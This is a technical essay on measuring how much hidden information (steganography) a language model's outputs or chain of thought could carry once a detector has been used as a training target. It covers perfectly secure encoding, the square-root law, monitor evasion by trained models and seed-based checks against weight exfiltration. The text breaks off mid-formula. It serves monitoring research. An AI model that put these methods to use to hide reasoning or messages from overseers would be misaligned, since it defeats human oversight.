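# Estimating covert capacity when the detector has been an optimisation target

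## Covert channels, their capacity, and detectors used as training targets

A covert channel passes information through output that officially serves another purpose, without the overseer noticing. Large language models have ample room for one. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most sentences have several acceptable wordings, so the choice among them can encode information. Hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists is called steganography.

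AI developers oversee models partly by reading what the models write, including the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before its answer. They can check this text for hidden content with a detector, which may be a statistical test, a second model or a human reader. A low detection rate is somewhat reassuring. But if the developers have also used the detector's score to train the model, or to choose it from several candidates, a low rate could mean either that the model hides little or that it hides information in ways this detector misses.

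### The prisoners' problem

The usual setup for the problem comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in 1983. Two accomplices are in widely separated cells and want to plan an escape. Only the warden's agents can carry their letters, and the warden passes on a letter only if he can read all of it and finds it innocuous. He permits the exchange because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners must therefore hide their plan inside letters that the warden can read in full. One prisoner is the sender, the other is the receiver, and the warden is the detector.

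The story reflects a real difficulty in verifying a nuclear test ban. The "host" to a communication channel wanted to decrypt every transmission and check that it held the agreed message and nothing more. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that such a check is easy to get around. Suppose that every message has two valid encrypted forms, which decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives and finds exactly what he expected. A receiver who knows both forms can also see which one the sender picked, so the choice conveys one bit of information even though nothing is hidden in the decrypted text.

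A covert channel can carry as much information as the open message. In the digital signature schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message three units long uses one unit for the open text and one to prove who sent it, which leaves one unit free for covert information. This kind of capacity exists wherever the rules treat several outputs as equivalent, because the sender can encode information in the choice among them.

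Wardens can also alter messages instead of only reading them. American postal censors reworded telegrams in the Second World War. When one censor changed "dead" to "deceased" in a message about someone's father, the reply asked whether the father was dead or deceased, suggesting that the original word had carried a hidden meaning. Paraphrasing a language model's output is a similar defence, meant to destroy a covert channel without first finding it.

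### A model as sender, and as its own receiver

When the sender is a language model, the receiver may be another model, a person, or the same model a moment later. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) identifies the carrier as the choice among words or phrasings that would serve the user equally well. A model can send messages to itself because each new token depends on the tokens before it, which makes the chain of thought both output and working memory. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as communicating with itself through its reasoning.

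Some concealed reasoning does not use a covert channel. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy et al., 2025) calls a chain of thought steganographic to a monitor only if the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the particular tokens help the model reach the answer. A model may instead do the sensitive part of its reasoning internally while it writes. Its choice of tokens then carries no payload, so no examination of the text will find that reasoning.

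A model that can hide a number it is given may be unable to compute a new one in hidden form, so evidence of the first ability does not establish the second. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three abilities: hiding a given value in innocuous text, reasoning in an illegible but undisguised format, and carrying out a computation inside text that appears to be about something else. It reserves "steganographic reasoning" for the third, and reports that nobody has yet observed it in a production model. Other work uses the terms differently. Anwar and colleagues use "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning interchangeably, and *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* distinguishes only between passing encoded messages and performing encoded reasoning.

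### Bits, payload and capacity

The payload is the hidden information, measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers distinguish four possibilities, three distinguish eight, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. For instance, Roger and Greenblatt trained a model to open its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for a possible intermediate result. If all 18 are equally likely, the opening carries about 4.2 bits.

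A choice carries less information when some options are more likely than others. If a sender uses one word nine times in ten and its synonym the tenth time, the reader can usually guess the word, and the choice conveys about 0.47 bits on average. This average is the entropy of the choice, written H, and it measures how uncertain the reader is before seeing the word.

Mutual information extends the idea to a receiver who makes mistakes. Let M be the message that the sender encodes and M̂ the message that the receiver reads off. Then

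I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂),

which is the uncertainty about M beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has M̂. If the receiver always decodes correctly, nothing remains and the full payload has got through. If M̂ is unrelated to M, the subtraction leaves zero. A receiver who gets a single evenly balanced bit right 90% of the time is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so has gained 0.53.

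Covert capacity is the largest number of payload bits, per message or per token, that a receiver who knows the encoding can recover reliably. The maximum runs over encodings, so a measurement made with one encoding gives what that encoding achieved and no more. Estimates also depend on shortcuts. Roger and Greenblatt count the share f of n-bit messages that arrive perfectly and treat every other message as completely scrambled, which gives

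C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For 20-bit messages that arrive intact half the time, the formula yields 9 bits. The paper acknowledges that the formula errs on the low side. If a receiver always gets exactly one of the 20 bits wrong, at a random position, no message arrives intact and the formula returns practically zero, although the true mutual information is 20 − log₂ 20, or about 15.7 bits. Two other approximations hardly changed the paper's results, so the underestimate probably mattered little there. It could matter much more for a sender that conveys many bits but rarely gets a whole message through intact.

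The cover distribution is the distribution of outputs that the sender would produce if it were hiding nothing. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of these clean outputs that it flags. Its detection rate is the share of payload-carrying outputs that it flags at a stated false-alarm rate. A detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Formal measures of detectability compare the clean and payload-carrying distributions without relying on any one detector.

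For model reasoning, the cover distribution is itself uncertain. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting benign reasoning is circular, because it requires already knowing which reasoning hides something. Using clean samples from another model helps little, since normal reasoning differs a lot between models and training procedures. A published false-alarm rate for a detector of hidden reasoning therefore depends on an assumption about which texts were clean.

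### Presence, payload size and capacity

Work on hidden messages often merges three questions: whether the output carries a payload, how large the payload is now, and how large it could be.

A detector tests whether a text contains a hidden message, and it may flag every suspicious text without indicating whether a text holds one bit or twenty. Measuring payload size requires someone who can decode the message, or an indirect measure of how useful decoding is. One such measure is the steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues, the difference between what a receiver with the code and a comparable agent without it gain from the same message. Capacity is how much a model could send, which can differ from payload size because a model may have a wide channel and send nothing through it.

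"Could" is also ambiguous, because the text may have room for a payload that this model lacks the skill to write. Schulz and colleagues list three possible reasons why hidden computation has not turned up in production models: current training gives little reward for it, models have too little control over their own chains of thought, or the skill is hard to learn. If the reason is weak incentives, a small payload today is a poor guide to what the model would hide under pressure. It is better evidence about capacity if the skill is hard to learn, at least until the next model.

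### How a detector becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly as one that occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. When a detector is used as a training target, the goal is a small payload and the proxy is a low detector score.

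"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a detector. Selecting on a noisy score also selects for lucky noise (regressional). Selection can push outputs into a region where nobody has checked that the score still tracks the payload (extremal). An intervention can change the score without changing the payload, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything (causal). Finally, another agent can exploit the score for its own goals (adversarial), which is the only mechanism that requires a scheming sender and is the one the warden faces in the prisoners' problem.

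How much damage optimisation does depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, so that large discrepancies are common enough, then among the top scorers a better score goes with a worse result. The relevant quantity for a detector is therefore how often its very worst misses occur, which an average detection rate does not measure.

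The most direct way to turn a detector into a training target is to lower the model's reward whenever the detector flags an output. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes a related case. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned (they pursue what their developers intend) and 90 are not. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the rest, so nine of each kind pass, and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers penalise failure during training, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, training will probably produce that change. A model that passes then has only about a 10% chance of being aligned, which is the base rate. The post presents this figure as an intuition about training, not as a theorem.

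*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same site, objects that the penalty may also raise the base rate of aligned models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after it passes equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training changes both factors. This seems right, and it also applies to hidden messages, since a penalty may well produce models that hide less. But once hiding and non-hiding models pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass provides no evidence. Any remaining confidence that a model isn't hiding messages comes from beliefs about what the training did.

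Skaf and colleagues trained models with a penalty for reasoning that a simple automated monitor flagged, and the models learned to encode that reasoning in forms the monitor missed. In one task, this happened again each time the researchers widened the test.

Choosing among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different moments in training, optimises against the detector less strongly than training against it directly. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true detection rate of 40%, and the developers test each on 50 payload-carrying outputs. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will be about 27%. Testing that checkpoint on fresh outputs reveals the error, since its rate returns to about 40%. But if a checkpoint scores lower because its payload is somewhere the detector can't pick it up, its rate will stay low on fresh outputs too.

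Repeated redesign against the same test is easier to overlook than direct training against it, because no penalty enters the training code. Developers run the detector, change the data or the training recipe if the score is bad, and run it again. Their decisions pass information about the detector to the model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats overfitting, in which a system fits the peculiarities of its test data, as an instance of the law, and repeated redesign can overfit a detector in the same way. According to the post on validation, this risk exists but is far smaller in practice than with direct training. The post cites general experience for this claim but no measurements.

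A detector is optimised if its score influenced, by any of these routes, the training or selection of the model it now evaluates, and held-out if its score played no part. The difference is partly a matter of degree because, according to the reply on training proxies, training on a very similar proxy can degrade a test that nobody trained on.

### Twenty synonyms

A text with 20 places where either of two synonyms fits can carry 20 bits between a sender and receiver who have agreed which word means 0 and which means 1. That is enough to pick out one message from 1,048,576. If both words are equally common overall, but the word chosen in ordinary writing suits the tone of its sentence 91% of the time, a sender who chooses by payload alone will match the tone only half the time.

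The detector checks ten of the places and flags any text in which three or more of them contain ill-suited words. It catches 95% of texts that carry a payload, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The developers then use it as a penalty in training, after which it flags 5% of texts. At least three situations could produce this result.

- **0 bits remain.** The model has gone back to ordinary word choice everywhere, and every flag is a false alarm.
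- **10 bits remain.** Word choice is ordinary at the ten places that the detector checks, and the other ten carry payload as before.
- **20 bits remain.** At the checked places the words again suit their sentences as often as in ordinary writing, yet which word appears still follows the payload. The other ten places have not changed.

The observed 5% is equally probable in all three cases, so it is not evidence for any one of them over the others. We can now add a held-out detector that applies the same rule to the other ten places, and a receiver who knows the code.

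| Payload left | Optimised detector flags | Held-out detector flags | Receiver recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |
| 10 bits | 5% | 95% | 10 bits |
| 20 bits | 5% | 95% | 20 bits |

The held-out detector can distinguish an empty channel from a working one, but not 10 bits from 20. The text has room for 20 bits in every row, including the row where the model sends none. The held-out detector works only if training has not changed the word choices in the other ten places. If the words there also come to fit their sentences, both detectors flag 5% of texts while all 20 bits get through. Only the receiver's column shows this, and an overseer without the code does not have that column.

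## What theory says about detection rate and capacity

A detection rate depends on how much the overall distribution of the sender's outputs differs from that of ordinary writing, while capacity depends on how closely each output can follow the payload. Either can be high while the other is at its minimum. Suppose that ordinary writing uses "begin" and "start" equally often at some point in a text. A model that always writes "start" sends nothing, since the word is the same whatever the payload, but it is easy to catch because ordinary writing would produce "start" at ten such places in a row only once in 1,024 texts. A model that picks the word according to an encrypted bit sends one bit at every place, and its choices look exactly like those in ordinary writing.

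Encryption makes any payload look random. The sender combines the payload M with a secret key K of random bits, and the result determines the output S. The information about M that reaches a receiver who holds the key is the mutual information I(M; S | K). If the key is as long as the payload and is used only once, S is statistically independent of M for anyone without the key, so even an overseer who knew the payload in advance would find no correlation between it and the text.

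### Distance from the cover distribution

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a hypothesis test. The warden receives an output and must decide whether it came from the cover distribution P_C or from P_S, the distribution of outputs that carry a payload. Cachin measured the difference between them by the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

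D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log(P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is the average strength of the evidence that an ordinary output provides for being ordinary. A scheme is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

The link to detection rates runs through the total variation distance, TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P_C and P_S assign to any one set of outputs. Every detector flags some set of outputs, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by TV at most. If clean and payload-carrying outputs are equally common, the detector's accuracy is the average of its detection rate and the share of clean outputs that it passes, which gives

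accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2.

The best possible detector flags an output whenever P_S makes it more likely than P_C does, and it reaches this limit exactly.

Total variation is hard to calculate for long outputs. KL divergence is easier, because it simply adds up over independent messages, and Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound:

TV ≤ √(D / 2),

with D in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a divergence of 0.005 nats, for which TV is at most 0.05. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even the best detector then catches no more than 6% of payload-carrying outputs, and on an even mixture its accuracy is at most 52.5%. If the warden can judge a hundred such messages together, and they are independent, the divergence adds up to 0.5 nats and the ceiling on the detection rate rises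 to 51%.

By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence proves that detection is hard, but a large one doesn't prove that it is easy. If a sender never uses a word that appears in one ordinary text in a thousand, the divergence is infinite, because P_S assigns zero probability to texts that occur under P_C. The total variation distance can still be just 0.001.

A measured detection rate, by contrast, only bounds the distance from below. If a detector catches 40% of payload-carrying outputs with 5% false alarms, TV is at least 0.35. If it catches only 5% with 5% false alarms, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative because TV is never negative. Like the detector that checked only ten of the twenty synonyms, such a detector may miss outputs whose distribution is nearly as far from the cover distribution as possible. Inferring a small distance from a low detection rate therefore requires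 a reason to think that the detector is close to the best possible. Training the model against the detector removes much of that reason.

### Perfectly secure steganography

Even if an overseer knew that the distance was exactly zero, they would still learn nothing about the payload. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted payload and the cover. A coupling makes two random quantities depend on each other without changing how often each takes its various values.

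In this example, ordinary writing uses word A 75% of the time and word B 25% of the time at a certain point in the text, and a sender has one encrypted bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the sender ignores the bit and draws a word at the usual frequencies, the receiver learns nothing. If the sender instead writes A when the bit is 0 and tosses a fair coin between A and B when it is 1, the receiver gains about 0.31 bits per text on average. Word A appears 75% of the time with either method, so the distance from the cover is zero in both cases.

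Among perfectly secure schemes, the ones that carry the most are those that use a minimum-entropy coupling, which is the coupling with the least total randomness. If X is the encrypted payload,

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S).

Encryption fixes H(X), and perfect security fixes H(S) at the entropy of the cover. Only the joint entropy H(X, S) can vary, and lowering it raises the mutual information. In the example, the mutual information is 1 + 0.81 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits for the sender who uses the bit, and 1 + 0.81 − 1.81 = 0 for the sender who ignores it.

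The sender can do better still by encoding across many texts at once. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Boris Ryabko and Daniil Ryabko, 2008) presents perfectly secure schemes whose payload approaches the full entropy of the cover as the blocks grow longer, which is 0.81 bits per text in the example. The schemes work for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and the sender needs to know only that limit. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008), Wang and Moulin noted that several earlier schemes matched the cover exactly but carried vanishingly little per symbol, and they derived a positive capacity for covers with independent symbols.

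Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model (GPT-2), a speech generator and an image generator. They sent random 80-bit strings and estimated the divergence from each generator's normal output. The divergence for their own method was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while for existing methods it was usually many orders of magnitude larger. In its most efficient setting, their method also carried more bits per token than its rivals on text, speech and images, though not on uniform noise. At least among these methods, then, better concealment does not necessarily require a smaller payload.

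The paper reports that 30 seconds of synthetic speech could hide 225 kilobytes, which looks wrong. At 24,000 samples a second and the paper's 0.35 bits of entropy per sample, 30 seconds of speech contains only about 252 kilobits of entropy. The unit should presumably be kilobits, and 225 kilobits would still be close to the total entropy.

The theorems assume that the sender knows the cover distribution exactly and that the message arrives unaltered. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that exact knowledge is often unrealistic, since even good generative models only approximate complex distributions. A language model that hides information in its own output is in a better position than most senders, because the cover is whatever it would have written anyway. However, it would have to shift its word probabilities with the payload so that the shifts cancel out on average. The theorems show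 that this is possible, but not whether training can produce it.

The overseer is in a worse position because there is no agreed sample of honest reasoning to serve as the cover. Anwar and colleagues point out that even with such a sample, a test based on the message alone fails when the message matches the cover perfectly.

Whether a scheme is perfectly secure also depends on what the warden can see. Language model software draws each token using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value, the seed, so a warden who knows the seed can work out almost exactly which tokens an honest run would produce. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses this to check servers that may be compromised. A compromised server could hide nearly as many bits as the entropy of the response by choosing tokens according to a payload. The text alone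 might look perfect, but the tokens would no longer fit the seed. The check doesn't protect against a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour, because the server then samples honestly from probabilities that already contain the payload.

### Detectors with limited computing power

Cachin's bounds hold even against a warden with unlimited computing power, which is a stricter standard than most senders need to meet. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), therefore considered what a warden can detect in a feasible amount of time. Their warden sends requests to a black box that returns either payload-carrying outputs or clean ones, and must guess which kind it is. The warden knows the cover distribution, the encoding algorithm and all earlier messages, and may even choose the payloads. Only the key is secret. The warden's advantage is

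| Pr(guess "payload" when there is one) − Pr(guess "payload" when there is none) |,

which is the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A scheme is secure if no warden with a stated budget of time and requests can achieve more than a stated small advantage.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography in this sense is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample from the cover distribution. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. The sampling condition is modest, since anyone who can communicate innocently already meets it. The channel must also continue to allow some choice of message, because a payload can't be hidden if every next message is predictable.

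Hopper and colleagues define a cover so that each output may depend on everything before it, which fits language models well, whereas Cachin's provably secure construction relied on all orderings of the messages being equally likely. Hopper and colleagues give the example of network packets, whose sequence numbers rise by one each time. A sender who transmitted only odd-numbered packets would arouse suspicion even if every packet looked normal on its own.

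When a detector has limited computing power, two distributions can be far apart and still look the same to it. For example, a program can stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits that look random, but it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Its output is therefore almost as far from true randomness as possible in total variation distance. A warden with unlimited time could detect this by trying every key, but no feasible detector could if the cryptography is sound.

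The proof assumes that the key stays secret. Two copies of a model would have to store their shared key in their weights, so an overseer who can read the weights may already have it in some form. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, although finding the key inside a neural network could be very hard in practice.

### The square-root law

A sender whose model of the cover is slightly wrong faces much tighter limits, because each message that carries a payload leaves a small statistical trace and the warden can add up the traces.

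Let β be the embedding rate, here the share of messages that the sender uses for payload, and let P_β be the resulting distribution of messages. At β = 0 the divergence from the cover is zero. Divergence is never negative, so this is its minimum, and its slope there is zero if it varies smoothly. For small β the leading term is therefore the square:

D(P_C ‖ P_β) ≈ aβ²,

where a is a positive number that reflects how wrong the sender's model is. Over n independent messages the total is naβ². If the sender wants to keep this total below a fixed budget ε, then

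β ≤ √(ε / (an)).

With b bits in each message that carries payload, the total payload over all n messages is

nβb ≤ b√(εn / a).

The total payload grows with the square root of the number of messages, n. Four times as many messages allow twice the total payload, so the payload per message falls by half.

Suppose a sender wrongly believes that A and B are equally common, when ordinary writing uses one of them 75% of the time, and writes A for 0 and B for 1 in the texts that carry payload. The key tells the receiver which texts to read. For this error, a is 1/6. With a total budget of 0.005 nats, which holds the detection rate to at most 6% at 1% false alarms, the sender can transmit about 17 bits in 10,000 texts and about 35 bits in 40,000. A sender who knew the true frequencies could use the coupling described earlier to transmit about 3,100 bits in the first 10,000 texts with no divergence.

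The review *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) states the law for digital images, whose true distribution no one knows perfectly: a sender is almost certain to be detected unless the payload stays proportional to √n. Besides smoothness, the derivation assumes that the sender's error stays the same as n grows. A sender who keeps learning from ordinary texts could reduce a and send more. The messages must also be roughly independent, or the divergences will not simply add.

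The warden also has to know the cover accurately and combine the evidence from all n messages, which may be difficult with model reasoning. If the warden's estimate of ordinary text is off by more than the trace the sender leaves, collecting more messages magnifies that error along with the signal. A monitor that judges each output separately and never pools the scores gains nothing from a large n.

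The law does not hold for every steganographic approach, because a sender who matches the cover has a = 0 and the limit disappears. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) therefore overstates the law by describing it as valid regardless of how the sender embeds and how the warden tests. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt". In some models the payload grows as √n · log n, probably because the choice of which places to alter also conveys information. In others it grows in proportion to n. The 2013 paper attributes the larger disagreement to different views of which steganographic algorithms are realistic.

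### Whether better concealment means sending less

A sender who can change its error can become less detectable without sending less. The payload that fits within a given budget is proportional to 1/√a, so a sender who cuts a to a quarter can send twice as much at the same level of detectability, or the same amount at a lower one. In a paper on colluding agents, Ghanem states the common view that divergence "can be reduced only at the cost of covert throughput". The square-root law supports this only for a sender whose error is fixed.

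In theory, a sender has to trade payload against detectability only when the payload exceeds the entropy of the cover. An output cannot convey more information than its own entropy, which equals the entropy of ordinary output when the two distributions match perfectly. A sender who wants to convey more has to make the outputs more varied than usual, which changes their distribution. For the 75/25 word, the limit is 0.81 bits per text. To send a full bit every time, the sender would have to use A and B equally often, and a warden who counted words would soon notice. Below 0.81 bits, the sender can reduce the divergence to zero without reducing the payload.

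Extra places to hide information also weaken the claim. Ghanem argues that agents with access to tools can spread a payload over messages, tool calls and formatting, so that each deviates less and the payload is harder to detect at the same sending rate. Ghanem also concludes that tools lower the threshold rate, below which no detector beats chance. The threshold should rise under the paper's own definition, because a payload of a given size has become easier to hide. The paper has no measurements that could settle this, because Ghanem labels all its experimental results as placeholders.

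The results so far concern the distance from the cover distribution, which limits even a perfect detector. A model trained against one actual detector faces a weaker constraint. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) defines capacity relative to a given detector, as the number of distinguishable messages the sender can transmit without triggering it. In one of its examples, noise pushes every message into the region that the detector flags, so the capacity is zero. In another, the channel has no noise and the detector permits an infinite set of signals, so the capacity is unlimited. A sender's capacity can therefore vary greatly between detectors, even if the cover distribution is the same.

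A training penalty based on that detector's score pushes the model only to stay within the permitted region, so the full outputs may remain as far from the cover as before, or move further away. If the hidden information also helps the model earn reward on its task, the reward favours preserving it. How easily a model finds such a solution is an empirical question.

### Four explanations for a fall in detection

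When detection falls after training, the covert channel may have closed or narrowed, but it may also have moved to features the detector does not measure or come to match the cover, which is the distribution of ordinary outputs. A stronger detector can help find a channel that has moved. It cannot distinguish a closed channel from one that matches the cover perfectly, because the outputs have the same distribution in both cases. To tell those two apart, the overseer needs something besides the outputs, such as the key or evidence of what a receiver gains from them.

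| Explanation | Distance of full outputs from the cover | What a stronger detector would find | What it implies for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel closed | Zero, if ordinary writing has not changed | Nothing | Zero, if training removed the ability to send and not only the habit |
| The channel narrowed | Smaller than before | A weaker signal that needs more messages | Lower; under the square-root law's assumptions, a quarter of the divergence means half the payload per message |
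| The channel moved outside what the detector sees | Possibly as large as before, or larger | The channel, if the detector examines the right features | No reduction |
| The channel now matches the cover | Zero | Nothing | Anything up to the entropy of the output |

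## Upper bounds in bits

A covert channel is closed if no encoding can get more than a negligible number of bits through it. Showing this requires an upper bound that holds for every possible encoding, including those nobody has thought of. Testing encodings one at a time isn't enough, because each test gives only a lower bound.

An upper bound on covert capacity has to come from the structure of the system: how long a message may be, which messages can get out, and how much of the output another party can predict. If a system lets through only two different messages, each can carry at most one bit, however the model is trained. A detector's score cannot provide an upper bound, because training can change how outputs look to the detector without changing how much information they carry.

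### Message length

A text of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V different tokens, is one of Vᴸ possible texts. It therefore carries at most

L · log₂ V

bits. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. It holds for any model, prompt or code.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bound to how much a chain of thought can convey about the correct program. In its comparison, templated reasoning was 200 to 700 tokens long and free-form reasoning was 2,000 to 7,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is about 3,300 bits for the shortest of these texts and about 116,000 bits for the longest.

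The bound is loose because nearly all of the possible texts are gibberish, but it is still useful when the secret is large. The weights of a big language model may take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so smuggling them out in 1,000-token answers would take at least 480 million answers. The bound does not help with a password, which is short enough to fit within the limit for a single answer.

### Entropy of the output

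Ordinary writing is fairly predictable, so its entropy is far below the length bound. If a model's text averages one bit of entropy per token, a 1,000-token answer carries at most 1,000 bits. Rinberg and colleagues prove this limit with a compression argument. If outputs with 1,000 bits of entropy could reliably deliver a 1,100-bit random payload, anyone could store the payload in about 1,000 bits by turning it into an output and compressing that output, which Shannon's source coding theorem rules out.

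The relevant entropy is that of the sender's actual outputs. If an overseer measures one bit per token in ordinary text, that figure bounds covert capacity only for senders whose outputs vary no more than ordinary text does.

The entropy must also be conditional on the right things. Let M be the payload, S the output and X everything else that affects the output, such as the rest of the prompt. For a receiver who knows X,

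I(M; S | X) ≤ H(S | X).

If the overseer leaves something harmless out of X, such as the topic of the user's question, the bound is still valid but looser than necessary. If the overseer includes the payload in X by mistake, the bound can be badly wrong.

A model that always picks the most probable token is deterministic, so its output has zero entropy given the full prompt. But if the prompt contains a four-digit PIN and the model words its answer differently for each of the 10,000 possible PINs, a receiver who knows which wording stands for which PIN can recover all 13.3 bits. The entropy of the answer given the prompt without the PIN is therefore 13.3 bits.

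Language model software can output the probability of each token given everything before it, including any secrets in the prompt. The entropy computed from these probabilities is the easiest to measure, but it only measures the randomness of sampling, so it does not bound a leak from the prompt. To bound that leak, the overseer has to vary the secret while holding everything else fixed, which requires knowing which part of the prompt is the secret.

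Hidden reasoning is harder still, because the model works out the payload from the prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, so is the payload, and the mutual information between the payload and the message is zero. This is correct for a receiver with unlimited computing power, who could work out the payload without the message. The same problem affects Jin and colleagues' measure of the value of reasoning, I(Y; C | X), where Y is the correct program, C the reasoning and X the task. If the reasoning depends only on the task and random sampling, it is independent of the correct program once the task is fixed, so the measure is zero however much the reasoning helps. Reasoning helps because the model can't do all the computation at once, and mutual information doesn't account for computation.

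### A fixed set of permitted messages

If a filter outside the model lets through only N different messages, each message carries at most log₂ N bits. A model that can only answer "approve" or "reject" sends at most one bit per answer. A form with four fields and eight options in each can be filled in 4,096 ways, so it carries at most 12 bits.

Counting messages requires no estimate of their probabilities, so the bound holds for any sender as long as the filter works. The drawback is that the model can no longer do anything that requires free text.

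When messages take different amounts of time, the count has to include time as well. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use Shannon's original definition of capacity for a channel without noise:

C = lim sup (log₂ |Sₙ|) / n as n → ∞,

where |Sₙ| is the number of permitted sequences that take exactly n units of time. Suppose a sender has two signals, one lasting a second and the other two seconds. The number of sequences that last n seconds is the number that last n − 1 seconds plus the number that last n − 2, which gives the Fibonacci series. It grows by a factor of about 1.618 per second, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. A sender who uses both signals equally often needs 1.5 seconds per bit on average and achieves only 0.67.

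*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), published by the US government's National Computer Security Center, applies both methods to the Secure Xenix operating system. Programs there could signal to each other by filling up a shared table of files. Counting sequences gives this channel a capacity of 47.63 bits per second, and assuming equal use of 0s and 1s gives 47.28. For a second channel, through shared directories, the figures are 0.512 and 0.572. At least one of the figures for the second channel must be wrong, because the count covers every code, including the one that uses 0s and 1s equally, and so should not give a lower capacity.

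Gligor also advised evaluators to assume that a channel has no noise, that no other programs are running, and that the sender and receiver lose no time synchronising. Other programs can slow a channel by up to about 75%, but not reliably, so evaluators should leave this slowdown out of an upper bound.

### Recomputing the output

Free text can also have a tight bound if another party can predict it. Rinberg and colleagues' seed check uses such predictions to limit how fast attackers who control a server can smuggle out a model's weights. The system logs each prompt, response and seed, and a separate, trusted server recomputes randomly chosen responses with the same weights and seeds.

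The trusted server can check a response without generating it again. It runs the finished text through the model once to get the token probabilities at every position, then uses the seed to work out which token an honest server would have chosen. A check that compared only the model's internal activations would be much weaker, because a dishonest server could write any text and compute matching activations afterwards.

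If the arithmetic were exactly repeatable, only one token would be acceptable at each position, and the server would have no freedom left to encode anything. In practice, rounding errors differ slightly from run to run, for instance because the server handles a different number of requests at the same time. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were "branching points", where such errors could change the choice. The trusted server has to accept every token that an honest run might plausibly have produced, so an attacker can choose among them. If Aₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, a response carries at most

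Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ|

bits. A position with one acceptable token adds nothing, and a position with two adds one bit.

The paper's most general theorem holds even if both sender and receiver know the seed. The trusted server rejects any response of ℓ tokens whose probability, given the seed and the usual rounding errors, is below 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Since probabilities add up to one, at most 2^(ℓτ) responses can pass, so each can carry at most ℓτ bits. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a 1,000-token response can carry at most 100 bits. A sender who tried to convey 120 random bits would succeed about once in a million attempts at best. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could come close to the limit.

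The same theorem also limits the false alarm rate to at most V^ℓ · 2^(−ℓτ). This limit is below 100% only if τ exceeds log₂ V, and at those values the capacity bound is no better than the length bound. The rate at which the system rejects honest responses therefore has to be measured.

Another theorem gives a tighter bound if the receiver doesn't know the seed. It assumes that each position independently offers a choice of q tokens with probability p, and otherwise only one. For any small margin δ, a response then carries at most

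(p + δ) · log₂ q

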